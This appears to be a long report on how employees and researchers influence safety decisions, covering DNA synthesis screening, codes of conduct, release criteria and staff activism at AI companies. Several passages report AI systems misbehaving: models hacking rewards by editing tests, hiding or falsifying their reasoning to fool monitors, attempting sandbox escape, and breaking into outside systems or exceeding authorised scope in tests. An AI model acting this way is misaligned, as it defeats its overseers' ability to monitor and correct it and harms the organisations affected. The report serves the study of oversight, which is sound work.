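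Companies also had reasons to worry about themselves. A 2004 law made synthesising the smallpox virus without permission a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison. It covered viruses with more than 85% of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably included the relative that doctors use as a vaccine. Suppliers feared that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices. In June 2006, a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to have a 78-letter fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. The genome has about 185,000 letters and the fragment was harmless, but the story showed that many companies weren't checking orders.

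Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium that summer. The founders wanted to prevent misuse and to lobby for sensible regulation before Congress passed something they considered worse. They worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders, but the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

In 2009 gene synthesis companies disagreed over the cost of screening orders. A group of German firms had drafted a code under which software compared each order with a public database and a human expert examined the result. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed instead to check orders automatically, without human review, against a list of worrying sequences that they would keep updating. This was faster and cheaper but would miss more. Critics objected that many companies already did better, and by September the two had withdrawn their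 proposal. In November they joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which still exists and whose members follow a common screening protocol.

ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* announced a new consortium whose five founders claimed about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The consortium now has 36 members, and *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* also puts their share of the global market at about 80%. People may be repeating an old number, because 36 companies would probably cover more than five did unless the rest of the market grew just as fast. Either way, a customer whom a member refuses can go to a company outside the consortium.

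### What screening involves

For *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed 18 companies and other organisations in the field in late 2023. Most suppliers first confirm who the customer is and whether they belong to an organisation with a legitimate use for synthetic DNA. Software then compares the order with known sequences. Suppose a laboratory orders a gene found, with small differences, in both a harmless soil bacterium and the one that causes anthrax. If the order most closely matches the harmless version, it goes through. If the anthrax version is closest, an employee reviews the order and asks the customer what it is for before the company decides whether to fill it.

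Screening practice varied a good deal. The consortium's protocol called for checks on sequences of 200 letters or more. Six members kept to that minimum, and the others checked everything or started at 20 to 60 letters. Of seven companies that made oligonucleotides, which are short single strands, three didn't screen them at all and most of the rest skipped any below their usual minimum length. Only seven organisations tested their own screening regularly or at random, and very few had a defined procedure for reporting suspicious customers to the police.

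Kane and Parker contacted 56 organisations, and most of those that took part were consortium members. Companies that don't screen had little reason to talk to them, so practice across the industry is probably worse than they found. According to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the American engineering biology group EBRC, a company must show that it can screen when it joins the consortium, but nobody tests it again. If a member's standards slipped later, outsiders might learn this only from an employee.

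Most established members said that screening had a noticeable cost, largely because human review takes time, but many considered it reasonable compared with the cost of producing something dangerous. One scientist whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed argued similarly that selling the DNA behind a deadly outbreak would ruin a company.

### The United States rules in late 2026

The government published voluntary screening guidance for companies in 2010 and updated it in 2023. In April 2024 it issued a framework that required recipients of federal life science funding to buy from suppliers that screened. An executive order in May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

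The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works on nuclear and biological dangers, describes it. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers and check every order of 50 or more letters with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved. It must also report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved system hasn't cleared, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution can lose its funding because of one researcher's violation. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

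*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reported that several biosecurity researchers welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA but pointed to gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that an attacker could order many fragments below the minimum length from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules leave out machines that laboratories already own. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

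The largest gap is that a biologist at a privately funded company can still buy DNA from a supplier that does no screening. Suppliers that serve both markets may decide to screen everyone, but the policy doesn't require it, and those that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for it. Two bills in Congress would go further. The Senate bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis providers screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Congress had passed neither bill by mid-November.

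Monrad, Janika and Tessa, writing for the funder Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), want more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. This is a stricter test than the consortium's 80% because it counts each small provider as much as a large one. Small providers matter because an attacker needs only one provider that doesn't check.

### Codes and warnings in biology

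Scientists have more duties under general codes of conduct than under DNA screening, but the codes are harder to enforce. In 2021 researchers at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University, working with the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, published the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. Their ten principles include obeying the law, considering possible misuse, training staff and taking care over what to publish. Governments, institutions and companies can build the principles into their own rules, but a company that ignores them faces no penalty. Unless her company has adopted them, a scientist can't use them to argue that her manager must stop a project.

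The warning about mirror life was much more specific. Many biological molecules can take two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and all known life uses the same form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create bacteria built entirely from the opposite forms. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such bacteria, and natural predators might be unable to eat them. Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror cells themselves, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up her project.

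These scientists had influence over the work they were worried about, so this case is the opposite of Collingridge misalignment. They also acted early, when they thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. But the case is a mild test of whether a norm can restrain a company. Nobody was about to sell mirror bacteria, and the scientists didn't ask drug companies to give up individual mirror molecules, which are useful because the body breaks them down slowly.

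### Norms in AI

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, has had a code of ethics for decades and last revised it in 2018. Under the code, members should avoid harm and report signs of danger in the systems they work on, and they may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. The ACM can expel a member who breaks the code, but people don't need to be members to work at an AI company.

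The ACM code may not change decisions much, even for people who have just read it. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and two colleagues at North Carolina State University gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers ethical problems from software work. They told some participants to consider the code and found no difference between their decisions and those of the other participants. Answers to imagined problems are only a rough guide to behaviour, but the experiment gave the code a better chance of having an effect by putting it in front of people as they decided, which rarely happens at work.

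AI researchers need no licence either. Some American states can license software engineers, but the national body that sets the licensing exams withdrew its software exam in 2019 because fewer than a hundred people had taken it since 2013. Employers hadn't asked for the licence, so engineers had no reason to get it. A licence for AI researchers would also need an agreed standard of safe practice to test, which is hard to set in a field that changes quickly.

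Conferences have more power over researchers because they can reject papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began asking authors for a statement on the wider effects of their work in 2020 and made it part of a general checklist the following year. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) notes that authors tend to describe their work's effects optimistically, possibly because they expect reviewers to judge what they write. Admitting a serious danger gives reviewers a reason to object, so the requirement may lead researchers to write reassuring statements. It also applies only to published work, and Google DeepMind reportedly holds back some of its most valuable research.

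Biosecurity has an advantage over AI because DNA suppliers can check a physical product against a list of known pathogens when they sell it. AI developers have no comparable list of forbidden models, and they may discover a model's dangerous abilities only after testing it. But the pathogen list is becoming less reliable. Gammack warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that AI can redesign a sequence so that it keeps a dangerous function but no longer resembles anything on the list.

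### Do norms hold only where they pay?

A sceptic could conclude from these cases that a norm survives in a company only when it serves the company's commercial interest or the law requires it. DNA suppliers feared prosecution, bad publicity and worse regulation, Lilly needed approval for its insulin, and the warning on mirror life cost no company any revenue. AI executives' support for DNA screening also fits this view. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking the government to make screening compulsory, and points out that the burden would fall mainly on the DNA suppliers.

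One test of the sceptic's claim is what companies do when a precaution costs money and outsiders are unlikely to notice if they skip it. DNA companies mostly did badly. They often left short strands unscreened, and more than half of those interviewed didn't test their own systems. But some companies screened far shorter sequences than their protocol required, before the government recommended it. Kane and Parker suggest that the newer companies, which were stricter on average, may have been more cautious or had fewer orders to check. They may also have seen the recommendation coming.

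The 2009 dispute is harder for the sceptic to explain. Two of the largest manufacturers wanted a cheaper method and no law prevented them from using it, but they dropped it after criticism. The sceptic can reply that they were protecting their reputations, which is also a commercial interest. That may be true, but if reputation counts, almost any norm that a company keeps at its own expense can be explained as self-interest, and the sceptic's claim becomes almost impossible to disprove.

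It also leaves out how a company comes to see something as its interest. A scientist who helped set up the screening consortium told Nathan and Hyams that he had to "stare down" people who argued that a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox DNA to a customer who released the virus. They could also have claimed to be defending the company's interests. He persuaded enough companies, and screening became normal among the large suppliers.

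Suppliers outside the consortium weren't persuaded to screen orders, and they can win customers by skipping the checks. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, therefore wants Congress to require screening. His company already turns away some orders and delays others, and a law would make its competitors do the same.

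## How do researchers change decisions through their ordinary work?

Researchers who worry about a product rarely begin with a protest, because they already take part in decisions their company makes every week, such as which experiment to run and which tests a model must pass. Managers nearly always make the final decision, but they usually base it on something a researcher has measured, written or recommended.

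### Choosing the problem

Managers decide how many people and chips a project gets. Researchers influence those decisions by proposing projects, by showing in a small experiment that a project would work, or by describing a problem so clearly that other people take it up. In 2016 Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was a researcher at Google when he and colleagues at several institutions wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of the problems it described was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The paper gave researchers elsewhere a name for the problem and a reason to ask for time to study it, but didn't solve it. Ten years later Mills (2026), in the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, described reward hacking as one of two main reasons why the newest models are hard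 to control.

Researchers make some choices that are too technical for managers. According to Mills, some training practices make models improve faster but also make them harder to control. A researcher who picks a training method because it scores higher is therefore also making a decision about safety.

Researchers can argue for reassigning large numbers of staff, but only an executive can order it. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. In November it was reassigning more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security projects, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*.

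### Deciding what to measure

Executives learn about a model mainly from numbers that researchers chose to collect. Suppose a company tests an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) in a sealed environment, and the agent tries to escape in 2 of every 1,000 runs. A rate of 0.2% may sound reassuring. If the company plans a million runs a day, a researcher can report the same result as 2,000 attempts a day. She can also add a test of how much damage the agent could do if it escaped.

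Researchers who write the scoring rules for training influence what a model learns. If a programming exercise rewards the model whenever the tests pass, the model may learn to edit the tests. A researcher who foresees this can check for edits and withhold the reward for them, so the model learns something closer to what the company wanted.

But measurement is getting harder. Researchers used to catch many problems by reading the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. The sources in Mills's report said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version that satisfies the people monitoring them. An executive can't see this from a good score, so the people who built the test have to explain how a model could fool it, even when that makes their own work look less useful.

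### Setting the criteria

Release criteria are the conditions that must be met before a company takes the next step with a model. OpenAI sets out many of its criteria in its Preparedness Framework, which defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. Under the April 2025 version, a group of senior safety staff reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he had appointed decided.

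Researchers probably have the most influence over criteria when they write them early, because nobody's launch is at stake yet and few people have a reason to fight over the wording. Once the criteria exist, a manager who wants to go ahead without meeting them has to explain why they don't apply. But the company can still change them, since it wrote them itself.

In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed extending criteria to training, so that the company would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about a system's risk that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI called this a goal and admitted that AI companies can't yet match the rigour of those industries. Even an imperfect version would help a cautious researcher,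 because the team that wants a training run would have to show that it is safe enough, rather than her having to show that it is dangerous.

Anthropic's newest rule leaves a good deal to the judgement of its staff. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article from techtrenches.dev, points out that work on safety, security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend) is exempt, and that the company decides what falls under the exemption. Some projects could be classified either way. For example, a method that makes a model follow long instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and better at research. Researchers who describe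 such projects honestly, and object when colleagues don't, would strongly influence whether the rule has any effect.

Engineers can also build criteria for stopping a model into software. Fortune reported that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and pause the model automatically if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment and ends the task. Because these tools can act without a manager's approval, much depends on what engineers define as worrying behaviour.

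### Reviewing launches

The executive responsible for a product usually decides whether to launch it, after hearing from safety, legal and security staff. Researchers can report what the tests found, ask for repairs, or suggest conditions for the launch. Conditions are often easier to get than a refusal to launch, because the company can still release something.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. It offered the model to around 40 companies but not to the public. An unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get into the model the same day, according to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. A researcher who recommends limited access therefore also has to consider how well the chosen customers protect their access.

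### Publishing

A scientist who needs her managers' permission to publish can influence their decision by choosing topics, such as a new way to detect reward hacking, that help other companies without revealing much about her employer's products.

Nur Ahmed and three colleagues examined more than six million articles and 32 million patent citations for *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024), a study of how much companies publish on the ethical, social and legal side of AI. Most AI firms, including many that were prominent in ordinary AI research, published little or nothing on these subjects. Company patents also rarely cited research on them.

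Publications understate what companies do internally. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024), an interview study, reports that one participant's company was working on responsible AI but kept quiet for fear that a journalist would criticise the attempt. Ahmed and his colleagues' result may partly reflect this caution. The secrecy does harm even when the work is good, because other companies can't learn from work they never see.

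Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that rivals adopt safety methods once a company has published them, and he hopes that publishing will improve the whole industry. He also uses recruitment to spread responsible practices. When candidates join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them this.

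This first-hand account supports Ahmed and Jia's idea that companies adopt principles to attract scarce scientists, though it comes from an executive who is also praising his own company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but warns that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise the practices it is proud of, so a rival may overestimate how much researchers care about those practices.

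### Working with outside evaluators

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a company's models or examines its safety practices. Executives choose the evaluators and agree what they may see. Researchers then determine whether the evaluation is useful, because they know which results worried them and where the records are.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes an unusually deep form of outside evaluation. OpenAI agreed to give evaluators source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and to let them talk with the staff involved. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR, a non-profit research organisation, will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment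 tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish its findings.

Outsiders can sometimes raise problems that employees can't. One of Wang's participants, who worked in finance, had heard that external advisers find it much easier to get things done than insiders do. An employee who raises a problem may annoy the manager who sets her pay, but an outside evaluator can describe the same problem in a public report. This works only if the employee talks to the evaluator through an agreed arrangement. A later section covers people who lost their jobs over outside contact.

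Evaluators also collect evidence that staff could not easily publish themselves. In 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

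OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the government and six companies. Politics therefore helped to create this channel, but the company's researchers had also wanted outside help with parts of the work for years. It is hard to say how much each contributed.

### Advising policy staff

Companies have policy staff who write their public positions and meet legislators. Few of these staff train models, so they depend on researchers to explain what a model can do and how quickly that might change.

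Policy staff sometimes take part in release decisions too. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, and published it in stages over the year. That strategy came from the policy team under Jack Clark, according to a correction in the techtrenches.dev newsletter, which had first credited Amodei, the leader of the research team. A researcher with a worrying result may do better to tell a colleague in policy before the head of the product.

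On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a limit on the most powerful AI systems until developers have reliable ways to control them, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, called his statement the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Eight days later Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported. This suggests that a scientist's argument became company policy, or at least company rhetoric. But Pachocki is an executive himself, so this is weak evidence of how much influence a junior researcher's memo would have.

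### What interviews with ethics staff found

Most research on whether these channels work covers people employed to work on responsible AI. The studies came out in 2023 and 2024, so they describe companies before autonomous agents were common.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing AI ethics into products and found three obstacles. Launch dates took priority over everything else. Companies set numerical goals, and ethical improvements were hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisation broke up teams, so staff lost knowledge and the colleagues they relied on.

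For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 software engineers, product managers and researchers in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so in the previous three years. The interviewees had little authority over products and depended on informal relationships and the support of senior leaders. They did better when they could make their work routine, for example by adding a step to the release process or giving engineers an easy-to-use tool. The paper also describes earlier research on piggybacking, in which ethics staff add their questions to a review that every product already goes through, such as the privacy review.

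They persuaded product teams more easily when they argued that regulation required a change, or soon would, or that an ethical problem was a quality problem. Suppose a speech recognition program makes twice as many errors with one regional accent. An engineer may be more likely to get this fixed by calling it a defect than by calling it unfair. But the same arguments fail when a product works well and is legal. A program that lets an employer watch its staff all day may have no defects, so people who think it shouldn't exist have no defect to report. The paper's title refers to this limit. A minimum viable product is the simplest version that a company can sell, and minimum viable ethics is the part of ethics that fits existing business reasons.

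Unlike Ali, Wang and colleagues asked what had worked. Between July and September 2023 they interviewed 16 people from 13 companies, in fields such as finance, healthcare and entertainment. Ten were scientists or engineers and four were managers or executives. All 16 mentioned the fear of bad press. Six said it was useful to have a list of other companies' public failures, and one called this the most effective argument. Thirteen brought up customers. A bank, for example, can lose business if people stop trusting it.

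Companies also feared lawsuits they would probably win, because the other side could demand internal documents that might be embarrassing even if the case was weak. Good publicity motivated companies much less, except for one that wanted to live up to a public ethics award.

The arrival of ChatGPT and similar products made more people aware of AI's harms, but it also made companies more eager to build AI products. One participant said concern about responsible AI "got less momentum than the business".

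These studies share limits. Wang and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts and social media and sought people with some insight into priorities, so they were more likely to hear about successes. Many participants worked for companies that used AI rather than developed it. A safety researcher at a frontier AI company today may be closer to the decision, because her tests can determine whether a model meets the criteria. None of the 16 participants mentioned collective action, perhaps because few had seen it tried.

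### Why individuals carried the risk

Ali and colleagues found that people who raised ethical problems took a considerable personal risk, which was greater for those from marginalised groups. The obstacles they describe help to explain this risk. If a company has no procedure for stopping a launch, an employee has to ask for the delay personally, and colleagues who have worked towards the date for months will remember who asked. If the delay prevents harm, nobody can prove it, because the harm never happened. After a reorganisation, the employee may also have a new manager who has heard only that she is difficult.

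*It's about power* (Widder et al., 2023) found a similar problem among software engineers in general, drawing on 115 survey responses and interviews with 21 people across five continents. Some worried about simple bugs, others about military uses or whether their industry should exist. Even engineers in a fairly strong position often couldn't resolve their concerns, because they feared for their jobs or because the company's incentives conflicted with addressing them. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers need power, including collective power, to act on ethical problems, and that teaching them to spot such problems isn't enough.

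Written criteria reduce the personal risk of raising a concern. An engineer who reports that a model failed a test the company has already adopted is doing her job, not asking managers to act on her unease as a favour.

### What slowed the companies in 2026

The argument that had worked best in Wang's interviews became much easier to make in the summer of 2026, because frontier AI companies had failures of their own. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Meta and Google reported similar incidents, Google only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

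Both OpenAI and Anthropic then slowed some of their work. OpenAI explained its August decision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The dates of its September pause come from a later company statement, which unwire.hk summarised in *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

| When | What the company did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that its Astra model might be dangerous enough at hacking to reach the framework's "Critical" level |
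| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | An internal model had got round the barrier separating it from the internet |
| 28 September | OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Security concerns raised by its researchers |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks | To protect the model's weights better and improve alignment |

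### GPT-6.1 Astra

The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest evidence of staff influence, because OpenAI credited its researchers. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that the company was acting on concerns "voiced by its researchers". Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Exame reported that OpenAI said in November it had wanted more time to meet its safety criteria.

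Together, these accounts describe how tests revealed a problem, researchers raised it, and existing criteria gave executives a reason to wait. But they don't show whether anyone needed persuading. The researchers changed the outcome if they talked executives out of a planned launch. If the executives decided to wait after reading the results, the researchers' contribution was to run honest tests and report what they found.

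OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that week. Its most capable models were still under the pause that had begun eight days earlier, and the next day it signed the White House accord. A model that exceeded its authority in public would have been very embarrassing. California's lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of putting growth before safety, came too late to have caused the delay, though the company could have foreseen such a claim after Hugging Face.

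The delay also had limited consequences for OpenAI, which released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November. Researchers may find it much easier to persuade a company to delay a model by weeks than to abandon it.

### The November debate over unreleased models

On 24 November Mills reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful internal models. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only narrower products based on them. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first, or no longer appreciated how serious the risks were.

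The report's two dozen sources are good evidence that the debate existed, but much weaker evidence of how many people were on each side. The two companies employ thousands of people, and those who talk to journalists are probably more worried than their colleagues.

The companies gave cautious answers, and neither announced a general halt. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the risk begins in training, and that it had already delayed pretraining.

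Six days later Amodei published his essay, writing that Anthropic had moved pretraining from November to January and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, although it kept updating the Mythos and Fable models it already sold.

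Although the essay closely followed the Axios report, employees did not force the delay by going to the press. The techtrenches.dev newsletter points out that Anthropic had already disclosed in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, four weeks before the Axios report, that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining by more than a month. At most, the publicity may have affected when and how Amodei talked about the delay.

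Staff could still have influenced the decision earlier, inside the company. Someone had to make the technical judgement that the weights weren't protected well enough and the alignment wasn't good enough. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", but he was quoting Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which had already called for a slower pace. When the chief executive and the safety researchers agree, an outsider can't tell who convinced whom, or whether the summer's incidents convinced them all.

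The newsletter's writer doubts that the delay means much, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and only Anthropic decides when the safety work is good enough. He accepts that the company probably did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Amodei argues that six weeks is a substantial sacrifice when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem alarmed. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but the essay may have had little to do with the rise, because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

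Comparing what the worried employees wanted with what they got gives a rough idea of their influence. Those who wanted more time and people for safety got some of both, but those who wanted to stop training got nothing. Amodei called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Safety researchers therefore have an important task, because the company would have to rely largely on their tests to reach that conclusion. Mills's sources say those tests are becoming less reliable.

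The Axios report had a quicker effect in Congress than in the companies. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reported that Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the following year to act, and that Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm.

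## What have open letters, protests and threats to leave achieved?

Employees who can't change a decision through their own work sometimes act together by signing a letter, stopping work for a day, or announcing that they will all resign. Since 2018, campaigns like these have ended Google's part in a military project and put a dismissed chief executive back in his job. About fifty people lost their jobs because of one campaign.

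### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began by using AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping with it. The next month, employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. More than 3,100 had signed by the time academics backed them in *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The total reached about 4,000 (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*), under 5% of the roughly 85,000 people who worked for Google's parent company. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that dozens of workers resigned in May, though Gizmodo counted about a dozen.

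In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that broke international norms. The staff had asked for more. Google let the contract run out rather than cancelling it, and CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reported that it would keep working with the military on matters such as veterans' health care and search and rescue. Pichai didn't say who would hold the company to its principles. In October Google also withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles.

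The weapons pledge lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 Google published new principles that dropped its list of ruled-out uses. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and another executive, James Manyika, defended the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies ought to lead. In 2019 Hassabis had advised researchers to "vote with their feet" if they disliked what a company was doing.

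The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers. By March 2026 the system could help an officer choose a target, plan the attack and carry it out in a single program. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare* cites an estimate that it lets 20 people do targeting work that once took 2,000. The protest changed Google's conduct for several years, but there is little sign that it affected the Pentagon's capabilities.

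### An early explanation

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) tries to explain why campaigns like this one succeeded. It covers campaigns from 2013 to 2019, including some outside companies. In 2018, for example, 50 researchers promised to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with an arms company, and the university soon said it would not develop autonomous weapons. In November of that year, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment. Google then stopped requiring full-time staff to take such complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

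One of the two theories Belfield applied concerns epistemic communities, which political scientists define as networks of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and want the same policy. Such experts persuade best when the issue is new and uncertain, they can reach the people who decide, the decision is still at an early, technical stage, and they are more united than their opponents. Belfield thought all of this held for AI, but that the chance to influence policy would shrink as the issue became familiar and political.

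The other theory concerns bargaining between workers and managers. AI scientists were hard to replace, their products needed constant maintenance, and companies that sold to the public feared bad publicity. A firm like Palantir, which sells to a few large clients, had less to fear. Some scientists were also willing to leave: in a small survey of British technology workers, 16% of those in AI said they had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers overall. But few AI scientists belonged to a union, and many had signed agreements not to disclose what they knew.

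He left open whether the supply of AI scientists would catch up with demand and whether the scientists would stay united. Pay in 2025 and 2026 shows that supply did not catch up, at least for the top scientists. Their unity over military work seems to have weakened. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites some evidence, mostly from outside academic journals, that large AI companies now do more military work with less resistance from their staff.

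Belfield also described employees as veto players, people who must agree before a change can happen. On this view, if the government and managers want military AI but staff refuse to build it, it doesn't get built. But Google's staff could only stop Google from working on Maven. The Pentagon could go to other companies, so blocking the project would have required refusals at every capable supplier.

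### Project Nimbus

Google reacted very differently in 2024. Three years earlier, it and Amazon had won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. In October 2021, about 90 employees at Google and 300 at Amazon signed an anonymous letter asking their companies to withdraw, but neither company did.

On 16 April 2024, during the war in Gaza, the group No Tech for Apartheid held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to protest against the company's cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and had dismissed about 50 within a week, saying they had disrupted work. Some of those dismissed said they had only stood nearby, and a group of them complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American labour law. Google kept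 the contract, which it said was for ordinary government work rather than weapons or intelligence.

About 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter that May asking the company to drop its military customers, but Google kept them. TIME magazine reported in August that the signatories made up about 5% of the laboratory, roughly the same share as had signed the Maven letter.

Several things had changed since Maven. Nimbus would have been far more expensive to give up than Maven, which Google had told its staff was worth only about $9 million, though leaked emails showed it hoped for much more. Google had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, which showed that it could manage with fewer people. Occupying an office also gave managers grounds for dismissal that signing a letter had not.

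### The letter that restored a chief executive

The most successful threat to leave came at OpenAI and had little to do with caution about AI. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the president, resigned in protest. By Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire both men and any colleagues who wanted to follow.

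That day hundreds of employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member who had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman still ran OpenAI in late 2026.

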